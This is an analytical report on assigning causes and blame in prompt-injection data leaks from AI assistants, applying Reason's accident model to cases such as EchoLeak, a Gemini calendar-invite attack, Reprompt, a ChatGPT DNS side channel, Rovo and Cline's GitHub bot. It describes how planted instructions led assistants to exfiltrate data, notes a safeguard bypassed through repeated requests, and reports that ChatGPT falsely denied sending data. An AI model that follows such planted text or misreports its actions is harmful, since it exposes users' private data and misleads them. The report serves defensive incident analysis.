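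In Brostoff and Sasse's example, crossing a street is dangerous whether or not the drivers are trying to hit you. A pedestrian avoids a careless driver and an assassin in the same way, by crossing when no cars are coming. Brostoff and Sasse later classify stepping out without looking as the unsecure act and the lack of a pedestrian bridge as the latent failure. The pedestrian and the city can both act on this analysis without knowing the drivers' motives.

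The comparison has limits, because an assassin can wait around the corner until the road looks clear. It is also unclear what looking before crossing would mean in the EchoLeak case, since the employee asked an ordinary question and could not see which emails the software would retrieve to answer it. The bridge is a much better analogy, because keeping strangers' mail out of the input that holds private files would protect the employee whatever the sender wanted.

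Unlike Reason, Brostoff and Sasse treat an unsecure act as necessary for a breach, though not sufficient. Reason allowed other triggers to complete an accident sequence. Their model therefore "assumes that security breaches are due to people inside the organization", even when outsiders or natural disasters start them. This follows from how they set up the model, and they offer no data for it. An investigator who followed Brostoff and Sasse strictly would have to find an unsecure act before she could explain EchoLeak, and the closest candidate would be the employee's question. She would then be blaming a user for ordinary use, although they wrote the paper to oppose blaming users in this way.

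Figures on data breaches also fit their assumption poorly. Erickson and Howard's *A Case of Mistaken Identity* analysed 589 incidents of compromised data between 1980 and 2006 to see how far organisations were responsible. Excluding one very large breach at the data company Acxiom, hackers accounted for the largest volume of compromised records. Some of the records hackers took may also have been badly protected, so hacking and poor protection can both explain the same theft.

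In their main worked example, Brostoff and Sasse imagine that after a chairman gives a talk, a thief takes his laptop, which holds unencrypted business secrets. They consider how each of Reason's categories might explain the missing encryption. The chairman may have skipped it routinely to save effort, relied on the mistaken rule that nobody would touch the boss's laptop, forgotten it under the stress of speaking, or pressed the wrong button. They rule out sabotage because he presumably didn't want the secrets to get out. They then work upwards to the manager who hired no guard, the security department that had not audited the laptop, and the board that saw security as a financial burden. They never assign the thief a category, and they leave him out of their diagram of the breach, which does include a press call and a question-and-answer session.

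Brostoff and Sasse had trouble classifying even the acts of insiders. Unix computers show users a record of recent logins when they log in, but most people ignore it, so they would not notice that someone had used their account in the middle of the night. Brostoff and Sasse found that ignoring the record could be classed as a failure of attention or a routine violation, which are both active failures, or as a latent failure, since it resembles skipped maintenance and makes an intruder harder to catch. They suggest applying every category to every act and then choosing where to intervene according to budget, time and skills.

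An investigator could call the attacker's email an active failure for one purpose and a trigger for another. This is practical for generating ideas for repairs, but less helpful in a report that is supposed to state what happened, because readers will take the label as a finding.

Brostoff and Sasse listed several disadvantages of their model. It depends on trustworthy hardware and software, and its quality depends on the expertise of the people who apply it. It identifies problems without showing how to fix them, and it leaves out important variables. Of these, the dependence on trustworthy software matters most for AI assistants. With passwords and laptops, Brostoff and Sasse could mostly treat the machine as reliable and focus on human error. A language model is harder to treat that way because it may follow a stranger's instructions on one occasion and not on the next. They called their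 paper a demonstration of feasibility, and one largely imaginary case can hardly show more than that. It shows that an analyst can do much of the analysis without classifying the attacker, but they did not test whether the analyst would find the right causes.

### A local trigger that someone sent on purpose

An investigator can include the attacker in her account without treating him as an operator who went wrong, because Reason's list of local triggers is open. On this middle position, the email was a local trigger because it combined with the latent conditions to breach the defences, but it was not an active failure because its sender neither worked in the system nor came under its rules. The position also fits the idea of a dangerous world, in which thieves in general are a standing hazard, like traffic, and one message that arrives on a particular day is a trigger.

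Calling the email a trigger requires evidence, even though Reason's list of triggers ends in "etc." and could admit almost anything. An investigator has to show that the leak needed a message of that kind and that the message contributed to the leak in combination with weaknesses already in place. The published account of EchoLeak supports both points. The omission of the email from Copilot's sources would not count as a trigger, because the leak did not need it.

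A more serious objection is that the label "trigger" groups a thief with the high tide at Zeebrugge and the cold night before the Challenger launch. Those were natural events, whereas Aim's researchers wrote their email to get past Microsoft's classifier. The investigator can deal with this by recording both that the message was a trigger and that someone sent it on purpose. She needs to record intent anyway, because the employee's question was also a trigger, and the report should distinguish theft from ordinary work.

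Calling the email a trigger does not excuse the vendor either. James Reason expected people to anticipate some triggers, and a hostile email was one of them after the Copilot flaw of February 2024.

### The same sentence from two senders

A thought experiment helps show what the sender's intention does and does not explain. Suppose an assistant reads an email containing a sentence that asks it to publish the current price list on a public web page. In one version, a thief wrote the sentence and emailed it from outside the organization. In the other, a colleague wrote it as a setting for a reporting tool that publishes the customers' price list every week, then pasted it into an email about the tool. In both versions, the assistant finds the confidential price list, follows the instruction and publishes that list on the page.

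Once the sentence is in the mailbox, the sender's intent does not affect how the assistant leaks the file. The model receives the same words from both senders, and the same gaps let the data out. An investigator who removed one factor at a time and reran the case would get the same results for both. A filter that treats outside mail differently would stop only the thief's message, but it would do so because of where the message came from, and it would treat an honest supplier's message the same way.

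The attacker's intention explains why the sentence was there and what happens to the price list afterwards. How much it helps explain the leak itself depends on the defences. If an assistant is poorly protected, a stray instruction could cause the leak by accident. In EchoLeak, however, an innocent message would have had to be retrieved by the search software, get past the classifier and the link filter, and use a site on the permitted list. Nobody would write such a message by chance. The researchers' purpose explains why one message exploited so many gaps, but it doesn't explain why the gaps existed.

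In Reason's terms, if either sender committed an active failure, it was the colleague, who works in the system and put an instruction meant for one tool where another would read it. That act was a slip or a mistake, and it had an immediate bad effect that nobody wanted. The thief's act counts only if sabotage includes acts by outsiders. On a strict reading, the term therefore applies to the innocent sender and not the guilty one, so "active failure" cannot be a measure of guilt.

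Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act was wrong mainly by the person's mental state, but judge blame and punishment by both the mental state and the causal link to the harm. The thief and the colleague have the same causal link to the leak, so an investigator who feels that the thief's email must be the greater failure may be responding to its wrongness. That wrongness is a good reason to call the police, but she learns nothing more about the filter from it.

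In the EchoLeak demonstration, Aim's researchers wrote an email to break Copilot's defences, and then reported the flaw to Microsoft. They did not intend damage, so their act was not sabotage by the Coast Guard's definition. If the label "active failure" depended on sabotage, it would apply to the email in a real theft but not to the same email in a test, which would make it awkward for an investigator to compare a near miss with a later theft. The term "local trigger" avoids this problem because it applies in both cases.

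### How intention affects judgements of cause

The choice of label matters partly because readers may give a deliberate act more than its due weight as a cause. In Lagnado and Channon's *Judgments of cause and blame* (2008), participants rated events in sequences that led to a bad outcome. They rated deliberate acts higher, for both cause and blame, than accidental acts or physical events, and later events higher than earlier ones. In a second experiment, participants again rated intentional actions higher. Foreseeability also had a strong effect, with actions seeming more causal when the outcome was easy to foresee. Lagnado and Channon think the results best fit the psychologist Mark Alicke's theory of "culpable control", in which the wish to blame someone can affect people's view of what that person caused.

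The attacker intended the leak, while the vendor's designers did not and made their choices months or years before it. Readers would therefore tend to give the attacker's email more causal weight than the design, even if both were equally necessary. Calling the email the active failure could strengthen that tendency, since readers already associate the term with whoever did the damage. Evidence that the vendor had been warned would weaken it by making the leak look foreseeable.

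Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, tested a situation closer to prompt injection, in which one person carries out another's instructions. Participants read that Adam told Ben to attack a woman and that Ben's attack killed her. When 90 people divided the causal responsibility, Ben received on average 58% and Adam 42%. In a later study with 136 people, the researchers varied what each man had intended. When Adam had wanted the woman only roughed up, he scored 80 out of 100 for causal responsibility and Ben scored 95. When Adam had wanted her dead, the scores were 89 and 92, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ben's intention did not affect how people divided responsibility between the two men.

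Adam's distance from the killing thus counted in his favour only when he had not intended it. A thief who plants instructions for an assistant intends the theft, so people might hold him as responsible as if he had copied the files himself. This inference is tentative because Ben was a man who could have refused, the outcome was a death, and many ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes differences harder to detect. Cheung and colleagues also studied members of the public rather than professional investigators, and neither they nor Lagnado and Channon tested the term "active failure". The experiments make it plausible that the label would draw attention away from earlier causes, but they do not measure by how much.

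*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) warns that an accident model's assumptions shape how an analysis is done and, through that, what it finds. If a form has one box for the active failure and the investigator enters the attacker's email there, the investigator may stop looking for acts by people at the vendor or the customer.

Companies also have an interest in where attention goes. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations about the theft of data from Equifax, a credit bureau, one commentator objected to companies that present themselves as victims. The commentator wrote that, by Equifax's reasoning, the criminals should be liable, and that nobody would disagree, but that holding them liable "will do little good". The commentary was advocacy, but its point also applies to causal labels, since a vendor can truthfully name the attacker as the cause and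 say nothing about its own filter.

Cheung and colleagues explain that, under the law, a free, deliberate and informed act by a third party can break the chain of causation and relieve the person who started it of liability. One important test is whether that person could reasonably have foreseen the act. A vendor might argue that the thief's email broke the chain between the product's design and the leak. That argument would be weak if the vendor had already repaired a similar flaw, because it could foresee that someone would try again.

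The assistant complicates all of these judgements because it comes between the attacker's message and the leak. Cheung and colleagues describe an example from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, in which a man deliberately throws a lit cigarette into a shrub. If the wind then makes the fire worse, people tend to name him as the cause, but if a second man pours petrol on the flames, they tend to name the second man. People who think of the assistant as like the wind will name the attacker as the cause of the leak, while those who think of it as like the second man may name the assistant.

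## Whether the user or the assistant commits the active failure

If the active failure must come from inside the system, the attacker can't commit it, which leaves the user and the assistant. The wording of Reason's definitions fits the user better. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) attributes active failures to "those at the human-system interface", which fairly describes somebody typing a question into Copilot. But users contribute more to some attacks than to others. They may only ask a routine question, or they may click a link or approve a step that the assistant has proposed.

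### A test for blame

Where one person's unsafe act clearly contributed to an accident, Reason recommends the substitution test, a thought experiment devised by Johnston, a human factors specialist and training captain at Aer Lingus. Investigators imagine replacing that person with someone from the same work area with comparable qualifications and experience. They ask whether the replacement would have behaved differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", Johnston wrote, blame serves only "to obscure systemic deficiencies and to blame one of the victims". In a variant, investigators ask the person's real colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have done the same.

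The substitution test helps an investigator decide whether to blame someone for an unsafe act. It can't show that the person committed an active failure, because the investigator has to identify the unsafe act before applying the test. GAIN Working Group E's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international aviation safety network, reproduces Reason's decision tree for culpability, which includes the test. Anyone who intended both the act and its consequences is classified at the first question, under sabotage and similar acts. For everyone else, the investigator considers drug use, then whether the person knowingly broke rules, and then applies the substitution test. A person who passes and has no history of unsafe acts has committed a "blameless error", which is still an active failure if it did immediate harm.

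The guide also describes a foresight test, which comes before the substitution test. The foresight test is whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as likely to increase the chance of a safety-critical error. For users of AI assistants, the answer depends on what they could have known.

### An ordinary question about the calendar

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo disclosed an attack on Google's assistant Gemini that needed very little from the user. The attacker sent the user a calendar invitation with instructions for Gemini in its description. Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events to answer questions about them, so the instructions had no effect until the user asked about their schedule, such as whether they had meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then read the planted description along with the other events. It summarised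 the user's meetings for a particular day and wrote the summary into a new calendar event, but showed the user only a harmless reply.

The Hacker News quotes Miggo as saying that many companies' calendar settings made the new event visible to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the summary could include private meetings, and that Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

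A user who opened the invitation might have noticed the instructions, but Miggo had worded them as a plausible user request, and people ask an assistant about their calendar partly to avoid opening every event. The new event might have revealed the theft, but only once the attacker could read it.

Google had more warning than its users. *Gemini AI Compromised Through Malicious Calendar Invites, Researchers Warn* (Constantinescu, 2025) described a study, published by August 2025, in which Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair attacked Gemini through calendar invitations. Google's developers could therefore have foreseen that someone would try this method again. An average user had probably never heard of the study, and one who had could have done little about it except stop using the feature.

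Asking Gemini about Tuesday's meetings was not an error, so the substitution test is hardly needed. The user passes it anyway, because any competent person would have asked the same question. The same is true of the employee's question in EchoLeak.

### One click on a genuine link

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, that required a single click. Copilot accepts a question as part of a web address and, when the page loads, runs it as if the user had typed and submitted it. An attacker could therefore put instructions into a link to Microsoft's own site and send it through any channel.

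Copilot had a safeguard that could strip sensitive data from outgoing requests, but it covered only the first. The researchers got around it by telling Copilot to do everything twice. The attacker's server could then send further instructions, each based on the previous answer, and the theft continued even if the user closed the chat. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

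The click is closer to an active failure than anything that happened in EchoLeak. The person operating the system made it, and the theft began at once. It was arguably also a mistake in Reason's sense, because the user applied a sensible rule (links to Microsoft's own site are safe) in a case where it did not hold.

If the link came from a stranger, users could have known that. In The Hacker News, Dor Yardeni of Varonis warns against opening links from unknown sources, even when they appear to lead to a legitimate site. Someone who remembered that advice might not have opened the link. Varonis also advises users to read any prompt that appears automatically before they run it. Nobody could have done so in this attack, because Copilot ran the prompt as soon as the page loaded.

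For a consumer product, the comparable person in the substitution test is any member of the public, with no particular training. Many such people would probably have clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, although Varonis gives no figures. If so, the click was a blameless active failure.

The answer might change if the user was at work and the employer prohibited opening links from strangers. The click would then be a violation, and the next question in Reason's tree would be whether the rule was workable. A recruiter who receives links from unknown applicants all day could not do the job and obey the rule, so the click would be a system-induced violation under the tree.

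### Approval of a step the assistant proposed

Some assistants ask for confirmation before they act, so a user who approves a harmful step seems more responsible than one who clicks a link. This report has only brief press summaries of two methods for such attacks. Both aim to run the attacker's code rather than send data out directly, but code running on someone's computer can usually read that person's files.

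The Hacker News describes an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, which affected the programming assistants Claude Code and Copilot Chat. It exploits users' trust in confirmation requests. The attack is also called "dialog forging", which indicates that the attacker falsifies what the user sees. The other method worked against Cursor, an AI programming tool. The Hacker News also reports that, according to the security firm Pillar Security, an attacker could silently change settings on the programmer's computer. If the programmer then approved a harmless command, it would run the attacker's code.

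In both attacks, a careful user could read the request and still approve it. The forged dialog gave false information, and the command in Cursor looked harmless because it normally is. Both users would probably pass the substitution test. A harder case is a user who approves, without reading it, a clear and accurate request to send a file to an unfamiliar address.

Reason takes a relevant example from the safety consultant David Marx. Two technicians each miss a crack in an aircraft's fuselage at night. One used a work stand and bright lights, as the airline requires, while the other just walked underneath with a torch. Neither meant to miss the crack, but the technician with the torch deliberately made an error more likely. In another version, the technician uses a torch because the stand is broken, there are no strong lights, and the aircraft is due to leave very soon. Reason holds the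 company ultimately responsible for that error, even though the technician knowingly broke its procedures.

A user who ignores a rare, plainly worded warning is like the technician who did not bother with the stand. If the assistant asks for approval every few minutes, in terms only a programmer could follow, the user is more like the technician whose equipment was broken. Such requests are what Reason calls a local trap, a lasting feature of the work that draws people into unsafe acts "irrespective of who they are".

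The substitution test is limited in these cases because it compares users with one another instead of with a standard. If everyone in an office approves requests without reading them, they all pass. The investigator can conclude that a different employee would have made no difference, but not that the approvals gave any protection. Attackers also have good reason to rely on acts that almost any user would perform, so users will tend to pass the test in the attacks that succeed.

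### Whether software can commit an unsafe act

The assistant could instead be the one that commits the active failure. Reason's definition covers only people, so if we take it literally, the model's compliance must count as something else, perhaps a technical fault.

However, an assistant now does much of what a front-line operator used to do. It reads the messages, chooses a tool and carries out the action. Engineers already use the word "failure" for such systems without asking whether it properly applies only to people. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), for example, describes how a single "failure step" by an AI agent can lead to further errors, and sorts such failures into ten types under reasoning, control flow and action. None of the ten is named for following instructions from the wrong person, although an engineer could perhaps classify a successful prompt injection as "Instruction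 Unfollowing", because the assistant fails to follow the operator's instructions.

Reason's own categories are harder to apply to a language model. *OntoPret* (2025) explains that his system classifies human errors by the cognitive processes behind them. Nobody has shown that a language model has the same processes, but an investigator can still ask which category the model's behaviour most resembles.

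The assistant's failure doesn't look much like a slip, in which a person carries out an action incorrectly. In the calendar attack, Gemini correctly followed the attacker's instructions to summarise the meetings, create the event and give a harmless reply. An investigator could call this a slip by treating the user's question as the intended plan, but then almost any unwanted output would be a slip.

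"Mistake" fits better. Suppose a secretary finds a note in her employer's diary asking for a summary of the week's meetings, and assumes that her employer wrote it. She writes the summary competently, but her plan rests on a wrong belief. The instructions planted in Gemini's case were similarly plausible as a user's request. But the secretary judged who wrote the note, and a language model probably does nothing equivalent.

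A violation requires a rule and, usually, awareness of breaking it. Vendors give their assistants rules, such as a standing instruction to ignore commands in emails. If an assistant's reasoning text identified a command as coming from an outsider and the assistant then carried it out, an investigator might be tempted to call this a violation. Without such evidence, the investigator can't answer the tree's question about whether the assistant knowingly broke a rule.

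An investigator of the Reprompt attack could easily see a violation where there was none. In one of Varonis's tests, Copilot removed a secret phrase from a web address on the first request but sent it on the second. An employee who did that would seem to be ignoring a rule he had just obeyed. The researchers concluded that Copilot's safeguard did not cover repeated requests, and they guessed that Microsoft had limited it to preserve performance. If so, the inconsistency came from a design decision.

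The poor fit is a fairly weak objection on its own, because human errors don't always fit one category either. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors*, which sorted hospital errors by Reason's model, found that some of the doctors' errors fell under more than one kind of unsafe act, and it needed an extra category for communication errors.

### The case for calling compliance an active failure

One argument for calling the assistant's act the active failure is that it comes last, or nearly last, before the harm. In the calendar attack, the assistant leaked the summary by putting it in a new event that the attacker could read. In EchoLeak, only an automatic browser request followed the assistant's act.

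An assistant's compliance with injected instructions also varies, and developers can make it rarer. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C reviews the available methods, including training models to put genuine instructions above anything in the data that resembles one, and marking outside text so that the model treats it differently. He writes that such techniques can reduce the chance of a successful attack, but gives no rates. Better conditions also reduce human error, though GAIN Working Group E say it "will never be eliminated; only moderated". If a vendor can reduce an assistant's rate of compliance as an airline reduces its crews' errors, there is some reason to describe the two in the same way.

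The label also leads investigators to ask why the assistant complied. That question is useful because a vendor has little influence over a thief but can change most of what shapes its assistant's behaviour, including the standing instructions, the tools and the material that the software puts into the model's input.

She could run the substitution test as an experiment by putting a comparable model into the same product, sending the same message to each model several hundred times, and counting how often each complied. If the rates were similar, a different model would not have prevented the leak. If the other model almost never complied, she would ask why the vendor had not used it or trained its own model to do as well. Either decision would have been made before the incident, so it could be a latent condition.

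### An inherently confusable deputy

The argument against calling the assistant's action an active failure is that the assistant did nothing unusual when it followed the planted text. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the clearest version of this argument when he proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Suppose a company's backup program can read every file and will copy any file a caller names. An employee who is not allowed to see the payroll file can ask the program for a copy and receive it. Programmers can fix this by having the program check the caller's permissions before it copies anything.

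That correction works only if the program can identify its caller, but a language model receives the user's question and the stranger's text in one sequence. David C argues that methods for reducing attacks try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks one. A classical confused deputy can be fixed, but in his view a language model always remains open to confusion. He expects that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and can only reduce its likelihood and impact. This prediction is based on how current models work, so it may not hold for every future design.

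On this view, the assistant does not err when it serves the wrong person, because it could never reliably tell whom it was serving. The decision that matters is the earlier one to give such a program access to private data and tools. David C draws the same conclusion for designers, favouring safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the assistant can do. He quotes a suggestion from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the NCSC addressed its call to the designers, builders and operators of AI systems. It did not ask users to become better at spotting attacks.

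The argument is convincing about the tendency to comply, which is a latent condition, but it explains a particular leak less completely. If a weak tyre lasted for months and then burst, causing a crash, an investigator would record the weakness as a latent condition and the burst as the technical fault that triggered the crash. An investigator of a leak likewise needs to record the assistant's compliance on the day separately from its tendency to comply.

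Whether that entry should say "technical fault" depends on what the vendor had required of the assistant. If the vendor had specified that it must not act on instructions in outside mail, and had trained and tested it for this, then complying departed from the specification and the investigator can reasonably call it a fault. If the vendor had set no such requirement, the assistant was working as usual, and its compliance was the latent condition taking effect. In either case, the investigator can record what the assistant did without deciding whether software can commit an unsafe act. This uses Reason's terms better than stretching "active failure" to cover a program, although that label does little harm if she goes on to ask why the assistant complied.

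### Blame and the investigator's next questions

An investigator who attributes the active failure to the user will next ask what was on the screen, what training the user had received and which company policy applied. These questions make sense when the user approved an action, and sometimes when the user clicked something. After the calendar attack, they would waste time and cast suspicion on the person whose meeting details were stolen.

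Blaming users may also deprive a company of information. Reason argues that people report their errors and near misses only if they trust the organisation to treat them fairly. An employee who expects a reprimand for clicking a link has an incentive to keep quiet when the assistant then behaves oddly. If the attack was designed to go unnoticed, the employee's report might have been the first sign of a theft.

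If the investigator attributes the active failure to the assistant, nobody faces discipline, since a company can retrain or replace a model but can't meaningfully punish it. She will ask how often the model complies, which wordings succeed and what else was in its input. These questions are useful, but a finding that "the AI made an error" could end an inquiry as early as "pilot error" once did. A vendor could accept the finding, retrain the model and leave the model's access to private files unchanged.

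Sidney Dekker, who writes about accountability after accidents, is sceptical of sorting acts into categories at all. Darby (2012), in *Paradoxes of Accountability*, a review of Dekker's book *Just Culture*, quotes him as saying that many organisations have found that "pigeonholing human acts does not take them very far". Dekker was writing about people, but much the same applies to deciding whether Gemini made a mistake or committed a violation. An investigator would learn more by finding out who decided that a stranger's invitation could reach a model with permission to write to the user's calendar, and what that person knew about the attacks of the previous August.

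## Which decisions count as latent conditions

It takes many decisions to build a product in which a stranger's invitation can reach a model that writes to the user's calendar. The textbook chapter *James Reason's Swiss Cheese Model* says Reason emphasised in 1997 that all organisations have latent conditions, so an investigator needs a test that rules out some decisions as latent conditions.

### A test with four parts

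She can build one largely from Reason's own requirements. A condition counts as latent if it meets all of these:

- It existed before the attacker's input arrived.
- Without it, the leak would not have happened, or would have been smaller or less likely.
- An identifiable person, team or company could have decided otherwise.
- It can contribute to more than one incident.

Reason defined latent failures by their presence in a system before an accident begins. The definition used here is looser on prevention than his claim that every cause is necessary. Strict necessity would exclude the Teams service in EchoLeak, even though thefts would probably have been rarer without it. The definition covers only decisions, so it leaves out circumstances that nobody chose, such as the high tide at Zeebrugge.

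Recurrence separates a lasting weakness from a passing event. If an engineer switches off a filter for ten minutes to try something and data leaks during that time, her act may be an active failure. If the company lets any engineer do this alone, that permission is a latent condition, because it remains in place after the filter is back on.

To judge whether a condition made a difference, the investigator has to say what would have replaced it. The replacement should be a product that someone could have shipped, such as the same assistant without a tool for opening web addresses it has composed itself. Removing the assistant entirely would prevent the leak in every case, so that comparison is not useful. Willison's three conditions for theft usually make a difference together, but the investigator still has to find out who combined them and what limits that person could have added.

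Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues, writing about health care, describe four levels in Reason's theory: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision and the organisation. This report uses different levels for AI assistants, because a vendor may have built its assistant around a model that another company trained. The levels are the model, the design of the product, and the organisation that shipped and maintains it.

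### What anyone could have decided about the model

A model's tendency to follow planted instructions exists before any attack and can contribute to any number of them, but it is doubtful whether anyone could have chosen to avoid it. Vendors can block specific injection techniques, according to Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), so a developer can decide how much work to put into resistance, and a product team can choose between models. However, neither can yet choose a model that never follows planted instructions.

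The investigator should record the part of the model's weakness that somebody chose. If the vendor kept an older model when a more resistant one was available, or if nobody tried known techniques on the model before release, those decisions are latent conditions under the test. Nobody chose the weakness that remains after such efforts, but connecting the model to private files was a decision about the product's design.

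### Open paths in ChatGPT and Rovo

ChatGPT can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that OpenAI describes as unable to make direct requests to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains how the security company's researchers still got data out. The sandbox blocked ordinary connections but could use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates the names of internet sites into numerical addresses. A DNS lookup passes the requested name to outside servers, so a program can send private data to an attacker by writing pieces of it into the name. Network engineers have known about this technique for many years.

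The attacker's text could be in a prompt that the user had copied from a website, perhaps one that promised premium features for free, or in the instructions of a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that one person configures and others use. The researchers built a custom GPT that posed as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results, the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. ChatGPT said that it had not sent the data anywhere when it was asked.

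When a custom GPT calls an outside service, which is the expected route for sending data out, OpenAI has ChatGPT show the user the destination and the data and ask for approval. The DNS lookups did not trigger this request. Check Point Research also writes that the model assumed the sandbox was closed and so did not treat the lookups as a transfer of data, although the researchers don't explain how they established this. If they are right, the same false assumption defeated both the approval step and the model's caution, so counting them as two separate defences would have overestimated the protection.

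The open lookups pass the test for a latent condition. They were available before the attack, and because ordinary connections failed, the researchers would have needed another route without them. OpenAI could close the path and had fully done so by 20 February 2026. Until then, both the copied prompt and the custom GPT could use it, and the researchers could also use it to run commands in the sandbox from outside. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw maliciously.

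Much less is clear about OpenAI as an organisation. It confirmed to Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem internally, but Check Point Research doesn't say when. A week's delay would be unremarkable, but if OpenAI had known for a year, the decision to keep the sandbox running would need its own entry in the investigator's list.

Rovo, Atlassian's assistant for its project-tracking and document-sharing products, could still leak data after customers had reason to think they had prevented it. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a file containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise the team's tasks. Rovo then adds the contents of tickets and documents to the attacker's web address and opens it without asking for approval. The attack works even if an administrator has turned off web search for the whole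 organisation, because that setting doesn't remove Rovo's tool for opening web addresses.

Suppose a company lost data this way after its administrator had left web search on. That choice fails the test, because the data would have leaked with search off, though a hurried inquiry might list it as a cause. The setting's narrow scope passes, at least for customers who relied on the setting, and so does the lack of any check on addresses that Rovo has composed. Atlassian's designers could have decided both differently.

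PromptArmor adds that Rovo also displays images from outside addresses, a well-known route for stolen data. PromptArmor doesn't describe a complete theft from Rovo by that route, however. If images work as well as the address tool, removing either one would leave a theft just as likely. Neither would then pass the test, and a product with two open paths would have fewer latent conditions than a product with one. The investigator can avoid this absurd result by treating the paths as a group. The latent condition is then Rovo's lack of a general limit on requests to outside servers, and adding one would close both paths.

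### Months without a repair

PromptArmor reported the Rovo flaws to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked the researchers but did not reply further during more than two months of follow-ups, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings. According to Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026), xAI received a report in June about a way to steal users' chat histories from its assistant Grok, and researchers could still reproduce the theft on 19 August.

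PromptArmor and Adversa AI both sell security products for AI systems, so they benefit when vendors look careless. Still, if a reported flaw stays open after the vendor has had time to act, it meets every part of the test for a latent condition in any later theft. Naming the condition is harder, because the dates alone don't establish whether someone at Atlassian weighed the risk and accepted it, the report sat in a queue, or the repair proved difficult. Each explanation would lead an investigator to a different person.

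### The order of events at Cline

A report about Cline, an open-source programming assistant with about five million installations, went unanswered before real abuse occurred. Cline's developers ran a bot on GitHub, built on Anthropic's Claude, that read and responded to every new issue (GitHub's term for a problem report or request). Anyone with an account could file one. The security researcher Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that an issue's title went straight into the model's input and that the bot could run commands on its host machine.

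The bot had few permissions over the project, but it shared a store of temporary build files with the process that published a test version of Cline every night. That process held publishing credentials. An attacker who controlled the bot could tamper with the shared files and collect the credentials when the nightly process ran. The marketplaces where Cline distributes its software did not separate test credentials from production ones, so the attacker could also use the stolen credentials to publish the version that ordinary users install.

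Rizwan (2026) gives the company's account in *Post-mortem*. Khan was criticising Cline and Rizwan was responding on its behalf, so the dates they agree on are fairly reliable. The table combines their accounts, but only Khan reports the follow-up messages, the failed builds and the anonymous email.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-handling bot |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub, and also by email |
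| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to reach the company |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly builds fail in a way that suggests tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the bot and starts replacing credentials, but deletes the wrong token for npm, a registry of software packages |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that he holds working Cline credentials; Khan passes this on to Cline |
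| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses the surviving npm token to publish an altered version; about eight hours later Cline replaces it and revokes the right token |

Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes of Khan's disclosure, so nobody could have exploited it on 17 February. The person who published the altered version used a token that had leaked earlier, and the failed builds suggest that it leaked before the disclosure. That it leaked through the bot is also an inference, because Khan calls the bot only the most obvious way in. Some retellings get this order wrong. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited "the same flaw" eight days after Khan disclosed it. The error matters to an investigator because it makes the disclosure look like the trigger.

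The harm was small. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source assistant, alongside Cline's command-line tool, and Rizwan writes that nobody gained access to user data. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs also considered the overall impact low. However, a credential belonging to Cline did leak.

At the model level, the planted instructions worked in every test Khan ran on a copy of the project, although he doesn't say how many he ran. The main product-level condition was that the bot could run commands while reading text from strangers. Rizwan concedes that this in effect gave every GitHub user the same ability. This condition passes each part of the test for a latent condition, and Khan thought the bot needed to do little more than read files and make a few GitHub requests.

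At the organisational level, Cline did not answer the report of 1 January. If the theft happened when the builds failed, Cline had 30 days to prevent it by acting on the report. The first-hand accounts establish only that the report arrived, although *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* claims that Cline knew about the flaw from that day. Cline has since promised to monitor its security mailbox and GitHub reports actively, which suggests that nobody was doing so reliably. If so, the latent condition was the lack of reliable monitoring rather than the one missed report, since the next report could also have gone unread.

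The deletion of the wrong token on 9 February is harder to classify because its role depends on which event is under investigation. It almost certainly happened after the credentials leaked, so it can't help explain the leak, but it does help explain the unauthorised release eight days later. The deletion was a single error, but the way Cline checked it was a lasting weakness. Staff looked at a management page that showed no active tokens and did not list the exposed one. The company now checks the credential itself, for instance by testing whether it still works.

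### An official inquiry into a hostile act

A sceptic could object that this test is too easy to satisfy after the event, that it gives the investigator no stopping point, and that outsiders seldom learn what managers decided. The best available answer comes from an inquiry unrelated to AI assistants, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US body that brought together government and industry to examine major cyber incidents. In May and June 2023, the group Storm-0558, which the Board linked to the Chinese state, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Secretary of Commerce.

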